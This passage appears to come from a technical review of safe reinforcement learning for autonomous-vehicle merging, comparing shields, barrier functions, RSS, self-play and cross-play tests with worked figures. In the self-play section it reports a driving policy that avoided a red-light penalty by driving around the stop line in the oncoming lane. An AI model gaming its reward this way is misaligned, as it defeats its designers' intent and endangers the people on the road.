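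The tests used two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright, with an adversary disturbing the motion. RHC-UCRL kept its cost within the limit for almost all of training. RH-UCRL, an earlier version without a constraint, persistently exceeded the limit in both tasks, though it earned more reward on the pendulum. These results show that the penalty works, but they are weak evidence about driving. Training also requires controlling the adversary's actions, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with real motorists.

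### Blocking actions that look unsafe

A policy trained against an adversary is cautious with everyone, including drivers who are plainly slowing down to let it in. A run-time check can instead respond to the current situation. One such check is a shield, which blocks any action forecast to be unsafe.

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, built an early safeguard against wrong predictions for a car turning at an unsigned junction. The car could wait or go at one of three accelerations. The system projected every other vehicle forwards at its current speed and drew a region around each predicted position, starting with 2 metres of uncertainty and widening with time. It blocked any acceleration that would make the car's path overlap one of these regions. The learner explored only the remaining actions and had no collisions during training,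 which ran to 20,000 simulated trials per network.

The widening region leaves other drivers some room to brake or accelerate. Isele and colleagues assume these drivers are not adversarial, and their safety calculation depends heavily on this. In their example, a vehicle's position has a standard deviation of 5 metres, of which 4 comes from the driver's control and 3 from noise (the variances add). The region extends 15 metres, and the driver is expected to steer or brake 8 metres clear of danger. A conflict would then require 23 metres of noise, or 7.7 of its standard deviations. They bound the probability of a deviation of κ standard deviations by 1/(2κ²), which treats errors in both directions as equally likely.

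| What the other driver does | Distance the noise must cover | Upper bound on the probability of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 8 metres away from danger | 23 metres | 0.9% |
| Does not react | 15 metres | 2% |
| Moves 8 metres towards danger | 7 metres | 9% |

Only the first row comes from the paper. The other two use the same formula for less helpful drivers, and the bound is ten times weaker in the bottom row than in the top row. The simulated traffic followed a standard car-following model that brakes for vehicles ahead, so the collision-free training took place among helpful drivers.

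*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with a Lagrange multiplier. A motion planner simulates each action before the car carries it out. The shield compares the car's predicted position five steps ahead with the paths its neighbours would take at constant speed. If it finds a conflict, it replaces the action with a command to slow down. Li and colleagues trained the policy with and without the shield and tested each version over 400 episodes at three traffic densities.

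| Density, as labelled in the paper | Average cost, no shield | Average cost, shield | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Medium | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Low | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Collisions differed by about three crashes at most, so they don't show that the shield made driving more dangerous. But there was also no sign of fewer crashes at the highest density, where average cost fell by about 90%. The full method, which also estimates future reward over several steps, had the same collision rates as the version with no shield.

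This is probably because the cost counts predicted conflicts as well as actual crashes. The shield blocks actions based on very similar predictions, so it removes most of the danger that the forecast can detect. If a neighbour unexpectedly speeds up, both the shield and the predicted part of the cost can miss it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly a car may use up its safety margin. It uses a safety margin h, as in Li and Azizan's every-step limit, which turns negative when the car is too close. At every check, the car's action must satisfy

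h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there. A smaller η makes the car approach the limit more gradually. When the planner requests an action that would break the condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that restores it.

A lane-change filter from Trinity College Dublin works this way. Hegde and Bouroche, in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, designed it for connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which share their positions and speeds by radio. For a car following another, they use

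h = gap − 0.5 × own speed

so the car should stay at least half a second behind its leader. (They add a small buffer, which the following example leaves out.) They set η to 0.0325 and run the check 15 times a second, so h can shrink by at most 3.25% per check, or about 39% per second.

Over one check, the gap changes by one fifteenth of the difference in speed. If the required distance stays fixed during that time, the condition becomes

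own speed ≤ leader's speed + 0.49h

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 14 metres behind a leader travelling at 18. The required distance is 10 metres, so h is 4 and the car may go at most 1.95 metres per second faster than its leader. How hard it has to brake depends on what the filter assumes the leader will do before the next check.

| Assumption about the leader | Leader's next speed (m/s) | Highest own speed (m/s) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
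|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 18.0 | 19.95 | 0.75 |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 17.6 | 19.55 | 6.75 |
| Has announced that it will accelerate at 1.5 m/s² | 18.1 | 20.05 | None |

Hegde and Bouroche's filter assumes the worst case, as in the second row. Before a lane change, it applies the same test to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. The car stays in its lane if either gap is too small, and moves back if a gap becomes too small during the change.

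They compared a learned policy that used the filter with one that did not, on a simulated on-ramp where every vehicle was connected. Over 100 test episodes, the filtered policy had no crashes in light or moderate traffic, while the unfiltered one averaged 6.3 crashes in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. Average speed was slightly higher with the filter in light traffic (28.4 against 27.7 metres per second) and slightly lower in moderate traffic (26.5 against 27.3).

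Assuming the worst reduces speed so little partly because the assumption covers only one fifteenth of a second, in which even hard braking slows the leader by just 0.4 metres per second. But because the assumption covers so short a time, the filter may not leave enough room for an emergency stop. Suppose no car can brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 35 metres behind one travelling at 21. Then h is 20, and the filter makes no correction, because it allows up to 30.4 metres per second even if the leader is about to brake. If the leader then brakes to a standstill, it stops after 37 metres. The car behind has 72 metres to stop but needs 75, even if it brakes at the same instant.

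The barrier condition keeps a car safe only as long as some available action satisfies it. When none does, Hegde and Bouroche's filter has to break the condition, which its optimisation permits at a high penalty. Their guarantee therefore depends on the leader not stopping in a way that leaves the following car without an action that satisfies the condition. This assumption is more plausible in a fleet whose vehicles all run the filter. They acknowledge that the filter does not handle unknown behaviour from other vehicles.

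### When every vehicle runs the filter

If all the vehicles cooperate, the filter can use each vehicle's intended action instead of the worst case. Hegde and Bouroche proposed this in 2024 in *Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions*, arguing that worst-case assumptions make cars conservative and traffic less efficient. Vehicles choose their actions in order from front to back, and each sends its choice to those behind it, as in the last row of the previous table. This requires a two-lane road and communication without delays or lost messages. The paper contains no experiments, and the filter that Hegde and Bouroche later tested used worst-case assumptions again.

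Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, also give every vehicle the same kind of filter, but theirs uses each neighbour's current velocity. Their method has two levels. The upper level learns to choose among five skills: cruising, speeding up, yielding and changing lane to the left or right. The lower level turns the chosen skill into steering and acceleration that satisfy a continuous version of the barrier condition:

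dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero, so h can't fall any further once it reaches zero. With α(h) = 0.5h, h can shrink by at most about 39% in one second, much as in the Trinity filter. Training adjusts α along with the rest of the lower level.

The method uses neighbours' current velocities, so it leaves no extra distance in case a neighbour suddenly brakes. It partly compensates by having the neighbour keep a safe distance too, but a human driver may not do so.

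In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the main version of the method got 97–99% of vehicles to their destinations on five road layouts, each with 15 to 40 vehicles. The best of four baselines got 48% there in the merging layout and 85% at the roundabout. None of the baselines had a run-time filter, and they still did worse than the method when their collision penalties were increased in one layout.

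Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles remain safe if they satisfy the barrier conditions at all times, but 1–3% still failed. One likely reason is that the filter uses a simplified model of how a car moves, while the simulator uses a physics engine. The upper-level choice of skills also matters, because a filter that corrects one action at a time can't undo a series of poor choices. When the vehicles chose their skills at random but kept the filter, success fell to 65% in the bottleneck layout and 68% at the roundabout.

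Ahmad and colleagues also replaced the barrier-based controller with a standard one without barriers. Success fell to zero in four layouts and to 14% in the fifth. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the barriers, because it replaced the whole lower level. Further tests varied lane width and the number of vehicles, but every vehicle still ran the same filter.

### The freezing robot problem

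A merging car that assumes q = 0 predicts a crash every time it goes, so it must keep p, its probability of going at each opportunity, at or below 0.05. If an opportunity arises every five seconds and p = 0.05, the car waits 100 seconds on average and then goes at a random moment. If the limit instead applies at every step, the car never goes.

*ALGAMES* tries to avoid the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its planner finds no safe path. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in 2010 for a robot in a dense crowd, and argued that better forecasts of each pedestrian's path would not be enough to solve it. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and a planner that leaves this out will find no way through even when one exists. Freezing can also be dangerous on a road, since a car that stops at the end of a ramp has to join fast traffic from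 a standstill.

Tests can easily miss the problem. Isele and colleagues gave their car 20 seconds to cross the junction, but did not count the time it waited before the forecast first allowed it to move. The car still ran out of time more often as it learned to keep larger distances, though a higher penalty for running out of time could limit this. Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic with more than eight vehicles because it might not offer enough safe lane changes.

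RHC-UCRL has the same weakness if its adversary can take any action. If another driver could always accelerate into the gap, every merge would be unsafe and a robust policy would have to wait. The designer has to restrict the adversary's actions for the car to merge.

### Assuming reasonable behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets such limits explicitly. It lets a car assume that other drivers will respond to danger within a set time and brake at no less than a set rate. The car must still allow for the vehicle ahead braking hard, up to a stated maximum. When both vehicles travel in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

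d = v_r t + ½at² + (v_r + at)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f, and t is the rear driver's response time. The formula allows the rear vehicle to accelerate at up to a during that time. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than b_f.

Suppose a car joins a main road at 15 metres per second, ahead of one travelling at 20. The driver behind responds within one second without accelerating, and both braking rates are 6 metres per second squared. The formula gives a safe distance of 20 + 33.3 − 18.8, or about 35 metres. The merging car can therefore take any gap that leaves at least 35 metres behind it and a safe distance in front, without predicting whether the driver behind is patient or aggressive.

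This rule allows more merging than assuming an unlimited worst case would, but it can require much more space than a barrier function that checks only one step ahead. In the earlier emergency stop, the Trinity filter accepted a gap of 35 metres, while the formula requires 68 metres with a one-second response time.

Drivers sometimes break the assumptions. One who is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to respond would need 55 metres instead of 35. Most merges are still harmless because the merging car rarely has to make an emergency stop just after joining, but if it does, the driver behind hits it. A driver who speeds up to close the gap is more dangerous, since the merging car may have to accelerate or turn back to avoid a crash. RSS requires a car to avoid crashes that others cause if it can do so without causing another, but sometimes this is impossible.

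The rule also doesn't guarantee that the car will stay within its collision budget. Suppose the merging car goes whenever the gap is large enough, and every driver who follows the rule lets it in safely. If 10% of drivers break the rule and hit the car, it collides in 10% of encounters, twice the budget of 0.05, even though under RSS the other drivers would be to blame for all of these crashes.

To meet the budget, the carmaker still has to estimate how many drivers break the assumptions. This is easier than predicting one stranger's next move, because the carmaker can pool records from a whole fleet. It also has to choose the assumed response time carefully. Assuming half a second instead of one would reduce the required gap from 35 metres to 25, so the car could merge more often, but more drivers would fail to react in time.

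## What the methods do in dense traffic

In most of the examples so far, the merging car had to deal with one other driver. In dense traffic it may have half a dozen road users within a few metres, so it has to satisfy more constraints at once. If each of five neighbours behaves as predicted 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does not is almost 10%. The constraints can also conflict, because braking for a cyclist in front brings the car closer to whoever is behind.

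Dense traffic also leaves less time to react. A car moving at 4 metres per second crosses a two-metre gap in half a second. At that speed, the RSS formula requires a gap of 4 metres, assuming a one-second response and equal braking, so traffic this tight breaks the rule before anybody merges. A five-metre car can't fit into a two-metre gap until another driver makes room, so a planner that looks only for free space will freeze.

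Braking also spreads backwards through a queue. If each driver brakes 20% harder than the one in front, gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared becomes about 5 for the fifth car back. The tenth would need more than 12, which an ordinary car can't achieve. The merging car may have started this without incurring any safety cost, since the collision happens well behind it.

*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of robot navigation, describes further difficulties for the agent model. Models that consider agents in pairs can miss patterns such as queues and opposing flows. Agents also hide one another from the sensors, which causes more tracking errors. Computing time can rise rapidly with the number of neighbours; fifty agents, for example, form 1,225 pairs.

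Zheng and Gu's driving tests had two vehicles, and SafeDiSTL's traffic task involved metering flows rather than steering cars, so they provide little evidence about driving in dense traffic. The studies below are more relevant, though most test only one traffic density.

### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

Serious accidents are rare even in heavy traffic. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue that a penalty in the reward can't deal with them. Their example is a car learning to overtake. A run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, and a run with an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by pr, which is negligible unless r is at least about 1/p.

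Suppose a pushier policy completes enough extra overtakes to increase the average reward by 0.3, but raises the accident probability from one in a million to two in a million. Training will favour the careful policy only if the accident penalty is above 300,000.

A penalty that large makes the total reward extremely noisy. Its variance is at least

(p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)²

which is roughly pr² when p is small and r is well above 1/p, and still close to it at r = 1/p. The table uses r = 1/p, about the smallest penalty that matters. The last column is the number of runs needed to estimate the average effect of accidents with a standard error of 10%.

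| Accident probability | Penalty | Variance of total reward | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | about 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | about 1 billion | 100 billion |

Subtracting a baseline from the reward, a standard way to reduce gradient noise, doesn't help much here because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate. If a run has probability p of an accident, the learner also needs 1/p runs, on average, to see one.

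Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the safety rules belong outside the learned part of the system. Their learned policy chooses a set of Desires, which consists of a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label marking each nearby vehicle as one to give way to, go ahead of or stay clear of. A planner with no learned parts then turns these into a path of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart. The path must stay on the road and must not bring the car close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at nearly the same time.

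This takes accidents out of the learning problem, but only if the predictions are right. One second is also a short time to look ahead. At 16 metres per second, the speed in their example, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. A one-second path covers only 16 metres, so it can satisfy every constraint and still end too close to a stationary lorry for the car to stop in time. RSS, which the same three researchers proposed the following year, does not rely on a predicted path.

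"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" tests its design on a "double merge", where vehicles arrive from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. The paper uses proprietary software, calls the result a demonstration and reports no collision rate.

### Whether a cost critic avoids the problem

Most methods in the earlier sections replace the fixed penalty with a separate cost critic and an adjustable multiplier. This solves part of the problem, because the designer no longer has to guess the penalty r and crashes no longer swamp the reward critic's estimates. With a cost of 1 per crash, the variance of the cost is only about p, the probability of a crash.

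But the budget is now tiny as well. Measuring an accident rate of one in a million to within 10% still takes about 100 million runs, the same number as in the table. The multiplier λ also has to be large, as the penalty did. In the overtaking example, it has to exceed 300,000 before training favours the careful policy, and the policy update then multiplies every error in the cost critic by λ. There would also be little data for setting λ. If accidents were ten times as common as the budget allowed, about 90% of 10,000-run batches would still contain none, and each of those batches would push λ down.

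A cost critic is more useful when it can learn from events that are more common than accidents, such as near misses. It may also learn from a few crashes which situations tend to precede them, and designers can generate more crashes by simulating roads full of careless drivers. They then have to show that reducing near misses or simulated crashes also reduces real crashes. It may not, since the highway-merging shield described earlier cut the average cost without clearly reducing collisions.

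### Conflicting hazards at a junction

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of cost at a junction with traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA. The car has to cross while a cyclist approaches against a red light, one vehicle follows a metre behind, and another drives alongside and may change lanes. The cyclist rushes across 40% of the time, yields 30% of the time, and in the remaining 30% slows down as if to yield, pauses and then speeds up.

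The car's policy receives each road user's type, relative position and relative speed, but no explicit forecast of what any of them will do. Each of the three road users has two costs, one for a collision and one for a high risk of collision, and each of the six costs has its own critic.

If the cyclist's cost favours braking and the tailgater's cost favours accelerating by the same amount, an ordinary multiplier method may learn nothing from either. BAP-SRL therefore gives each cost an extra weight w between 0 and 1 during training:

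w = odds / (1 + odds), where odds = λ × e^(ρ + 3Δ)

The designer sets the priority ρ, which is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the vehicle alongside and −2 for the tailgater. Δ is large when an action makes the corresponding cost worse than usual. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0, the cyclist's weight is 0.5 and the tailgater's is 0.12, so the car learns to brake. If Δ for the tailgater rises to 1, its weight rises to 0.73 and exceeds the cyclist's.

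The table gives collision rates over roughly 100 test runs per method. PPO has no constraint, and CRPO is another rule for combining several.

| Method | All collisions | Cyclist | Vehicle behind | Vehicle alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5% | 9% | 1% | 6.5% |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The fall in collisions from 23% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance in the test runs. But much of it depends on the designer's priorities. When Lian and colleagues gave all three road users the same ρ, the collision rate doubled to 18%.

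The best policy also had collision rates 10 to 20 times what its limits permit. Each collision counts as 50 toward a limit of 0.1 per run for each road user, which permits a collision in 0.2% of runs. Training may have been too short. It had 20 rounds, and at a collision rate of 3% the paper's formula raises the multiplier by only about 0.05 per round.

BAP-SRL had the highest average jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of the nine methods tested. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the braking needed to resolve conflicts. In a real queue, abrupt braking could endanger vehicles further back, but the costs cover only the car's own collisions.

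### Merging when there is no gap

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Safe Navigation in Dense Traffic Scenarios using Reinforcement Learning as Global Guidance*, Agarwal (2020) tested a design much like that of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but in tighter traffic. The simulated main road is full of five-metre cars moving at 3 to 4 metres per second, with gaps of no more than 2 metres, according to the thesis. The merging car has a 50-metre dead-end ramp.

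A learned policy observes the car ahead and the car behind, and chooses a target speed. An optimising planner then looks for a path that follows this speed without overlapping any other vehicle. The planner's collision constraint is switched off during training so that the policy encounters dangerous situations. It is switched back on for testing.

Each simulated driver makes room once the merging car's planned path comes within a certain distance of the centre of the main lane. This distance is up to 4 metres for the most willing drivers and close to 0 for the least willing. Agarwal ran 400 tests for each combination of method and traffic.

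| Method | Mostly willing drivers: merged / collided / timed out | Mixed drivers | Mostly unwilling drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 97% / 1.5% / 1.5% | 80% / 2% / 18% | 20% / 5.75% / 74% |
| Planner alone | 59% / 6% / 35% | 38% / 30% / 32% | 9% / 54% / 36.5% |
| Both | 97.5% / 0% / 2.5% | 81% / 0% / 19% | 35% / 0.25% / 64.5% |

By itself, the planner collided in more than half of its runs with unwilling drivers, despite a hard constraint against collisions. It kept aiming for a fixed speed and did not account for how other drivers would respond, so it often reached positions from which no path satisfied the constraint. The learned policy mostly kept it out of those positions.

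Together they had one collision in 1,200 runs. This is good for traffic this dense, but even the 800 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of about one in 300. To avoid collisions, the car waited a great deal, and against unwilling drivers it failed to merge in time in nearly two-thirds of runs. Agarwal regards stopping until a gap appears as the best option there.

Negotiation is easier in the simulation than on a real road because the simulated drivers respond to the merging car's actual plan, which human drivers would have to infer from how the car moves.

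### Pedestrians who learn to wait

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, used MAPPO to train a car and 12 pedestrians together in a simulated area 120 metres square with two junctions. The car can travel at up to 30 kilometres per hour. Each pedestrian decides when to go or wait. One who goes may use a crossing or jaywalk, and the probability of jaywalking is 0.25 times a temperament score between 0 and 1. The central critic receives these scores during training, but the car never does. A collision subtracts 50 from the car's reward, and there is no cost budget.

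In Aryan and colleagues' main result, training the car and pedestrians together cut the collision rate by 30%, from 20% to 14%, compared with training the car alone against scripted pedestrians, who always go. They also swapped the pedestrians, with 500 test runs per combination.

| Car trained with | Pedestrians in the test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | Scripted | 65% | 20% |
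| Scripted pedestrians | Trained | 65% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Scripted | 76% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | Trained | 78% | 14% |

Replacing only the pedestrians lowers the collision rate from 20% to 16%, because the trained pedestrians have learned to wait when the car approaches fast and receive a small bonus for doing so. Replacing only the car, with the same scripted pedestrians, also lowers the rate to 16%. This is a relative reduction of 20%, or about 20 fewer collisions in 500 runs. The 30% figure therefore combines a better car with more careful pedestrians, and a carmaker can supply only the car.

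Jaywalkers made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker's crossing was about eleven times as likely to end in a collision as one at a crosswalk. The car also drove faster within three metres of jaywalkers, at 8.1 metres per second compared with 5.4 near people using a crosswalk. Aryan and colleagues interpret this as a failure to anticipate jaywalkers. In another of their tests, however, the collision rate was still 15% with no jaywalking, against 16% at the usual level. It rose to 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking and 28% when half were. If hidden temperament were the main cause of collisions, removing it should have lowered the rate far more.

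They present joint training as a way to generate test scenarios and don't claim that real pedestrians behave this way. The choice of pedestrian model affects results. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) found that pedestrians with human limits on perception and movement had fewer collisions than CARLA's standard ones under the same conditions. Changing only the pedestrian model can therefore make the same car look safer.

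### Ten cars learning together

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduced IP3O, an algorithm that rewards agents for keeping a margin below their cost limit. In traffic, that margin could keep an agent within its limit when a neighbour's behaviour suddenly changes.

If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty above the limit is 20x. Below the limit it becomes a bonus of

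20α(1 − e^(x/α))

which levels off at 20α. With α = 0.5, being 0.5 under the limit earns a bonus of 6.3 and being 5 under earns 10, so there is little to gain from extreme caution.

The multi-agent test used ten cars at a junction and in a car park in MetaDrive. Each car had lidar-style readings and a network with memory, but no explicit model of the other cars. After 2,000 training episodes, the cars' total reward was comparable to that of MAPPO and one other baseline.

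Hazra and colleagues treat reward as the main objective in this test and report no collision rates or costs. A crash ends a car's run, so the reward partly reflects safety, but a car that crashes late can earn as much as one that drives slowly and arrives. The single-robot tests, which do measure cost, are much better evidence for the algorithm than this one.

### Driving learned by self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) used self-play to train simulated drivers on a far larger scale than any study above. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 road users in one world. A single network with six million parameters controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

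Each agent has its own random weights on reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and so on. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. An agent can't see the others' weights or destinations, so it has to learn to cope with all these styles.

The method has no explicit model of other agents and no cost budget. It penalises collisions in the reward, an approach Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned against. This probably works because crashes are not rare in this kind of training. Many of the agents are careless, the simulator adds noise to their movements, and a full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres. The algorithm also discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

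The policy learned to handle dense traffic fairly late. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the far lane still sometimes failed to merge after about 3 million kilometres of training, but after 90 million kilometres, every car got through without an incident in all 100 trials.

In the best-known result, agents drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For that test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the noise and set every agent to put safety first. Every driver was therefore a copy of the same cautious agent, so the figure is not comparable with human crash rates.

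Results with other kinds of traffic are more informative. Without any further training, the policy beat the previous best methods on three driving benchmarks. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the Waymax collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The roads and starting positions in these two benchmarks come from real recordings, but a car-following model controls how the other vehicles react.

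Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on much less experience. Their better model collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. In CARLA it had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GIGAFLOW, but did much worse overall because of red lights, stop signs and wrong turns. In some cases it had learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

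One of their tests closely resembles the merging example. A car on a main road and a car on a side road approach a junction on a collision course, and the side-road car should give way. Copies of the same policy controlled both cars. They never collided in 63 trials, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of them. Hiding the priority markings changed the outcome in one trial. The policy had learned to avoid crashing into copies of itself by following a convention that ignores right of way, which a human driver on the main road would not expect.

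Their training data also show how much each driver's safety depends on the other drivers. Pairs in which at least one driver had a very low collision penalty were about 19% of all pairs but accounted for 49% of collisions, and the other driver's penalty made little difference.

### Self-play compared with explicit models

Self-play still assumes that other drivers resemble some agent in the training population. GIGAFLOW's random weights make that population broad, and its policy responds to other drivers' actions, for example by turning left across oncoming traffic if the approaching car yields and waiting if it doesn't. But the policy has no memory and receives only current positions and speeds. If a driver refused to yield three seconds ago and is now moving slowly, the policy can't use the refusal as evidence of that driver's temperament.

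An explicit model can use such evidence, and it can also predict how a driver would respond to something the car hasn't done yet. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for dense traffic that samples many possible actions for the car, predicts several reactions from surrounding vehicles to each one, and estimates the average cost and collision risk. The car may then choose a small movement partly because the reaction will reveal what another driver intends. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than predicting the other vehicles' movements first and planning around them.

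The planner's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 100 candidate actions and 20 possible reactions to each, it has to evaluate 2,000 futures at every step, and each future includes all the relevant neighbours. A self-play policy does nearly all of its computation during training and needs one pass through a small network to choose an action.

Self-play has the stronger test results so far, because researchers have been able to train and test it on so much driving. These results don't show that explicit models are unnecessary, since no experiment here trains both approaches on the same data and tests them with the same unfamiliar drivers. A fair comparison would also need to vary traffic density and report collisions separately from progress.

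Several groups are trying to make self-play policies more compatible with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions". They use 30 minutes of recorded human driving to keep the policy close to human habits, and report that it coordinates with recorded drivers it did not train on. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the policy for behaving like a large model of human driving. This brings a learned model of people back into training, but the car doesn't use it to predict what others on the road will do.

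Other successors focus on the simulated world. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps and gave all its agents the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics, rewards and goals.

### From simulation to the road

All these results come from simulation or recorded driving. GIGAFLOW's designers say their work largely leaves out perception. Sisask and colleagues assume perfect detection of nearby objects, and they consider their collision rates too high for real roads. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses the lack of perception by training policies that drive from images, and reports that the learned behaviour transfers to real-world observations after the perception system is lightly adapted.

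Companies that run driverless cars study how to predict other road users. Waymo's researchers have released a large set of recorded traffic for motion forecasting, which Waymax uses. They have also released a forecasting network called Wayformer, whose design Sisask and colleagues adapted for their policy. This published research doesn't establish what software Waymo's cars run. Google's 2016 adjustment for buses doesn't show the method either, since almost any planner could include such an adjustment.

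An operator's crash record reflects its whole system, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where and when to drive. A low crash rate would be evidence for safe MARL only if the operator said it had trained its planner that way. Even then, showing how much the training contributed would require a comparison with another planner in the same cars.

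## Testing with agents the system has not met

Agents that train together may learn behaviour that is safe only with each other. If a merging car's partner yields 98% of the time, the car can merge every time without exceeding its safety limit, and it will pass a test with that same partner. To find out whether the car's safety depends on that partner, the tester has to keep the car's policy fixed and change the other agents.

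### Pairing agents from separate training runs

The simplest test is cross-play, in which researchers train the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, and then pair agents from different runs. For example, if the merging car learns to go first in run A and the main-road car learns to go first in run B, both will try to go first when they are paired.

| | Main-road car from A (always yields) | Main-road car from B (never yields) |
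|---|---|---|
| Merging car from A (always goes) | Safe merge | Collision every time |
| Merging car from B (always waits) | Both cars hold back | Main-road car passes safely |

Each run looks perfectly safe when its own two cars meet. When cars from different runs meet, one pair always crashes and the other gets stuck. Getting stuck affects the reward but not the cost.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure, the average score on the diagonal of such a table minus the average off it. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions from their own training run. The same calculation works for costs such as the collision rate, which in the table is 0% on the diagonal and 50% off it.

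A stricter test would pair agents that different teams had programmed from the same description. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They kept 11 versions that played well with their own partners, and trained each with eight seeds. The average score was 4.89 when both partners came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, so changing only the seed seems to be a fair substitute for the stricter test. But they tried only one cooperative game and one algorithm, Other-Play, which is designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. Ordinary training may be more sensitive to these implementation details.

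Cross-play results also look more precise than they are. Eight seeds form 28 pairs, but each seed appears in seven of them, so one weak seed affects a quarter of the results. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each seed in only one pairing per version when estimating uncertainty.

Some driving policies pass the test. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used self-play to adapt a policy from Boston to Singapore, then tested all 25 pairings of five seeds. At one late checkpoint, cars reached their goals in 94.3% of runs, whether or not their partners came from the same seed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to starting from a policy that imitated human driving and staying close to it during training. All five seeds shared that starting point, which makes the test easier than one with cars from another manufacturer. The paper's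 cross-play tables report success and realism, but no separate collision rate.

### Drones that learned each other's racing lines

In one drone racing study, agents were safe only with their training partners. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained four simulated drones together, each with its own policy. The drones avoided one another almost perfectly because their racing lines fitted together. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing or finishing.

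Geles and colleagues reduced this problem with league play, which trains one policy against a varied set of opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents are earlier versions of the learner. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, made up of four that ignore other drones and 16 from jointly trained groups. The resulting policies completed about 90% of the race against three copies of themselves. Their crash rate, averaged over races with different numbers of drones, was 23%, compared with 78% for policies trained alone.

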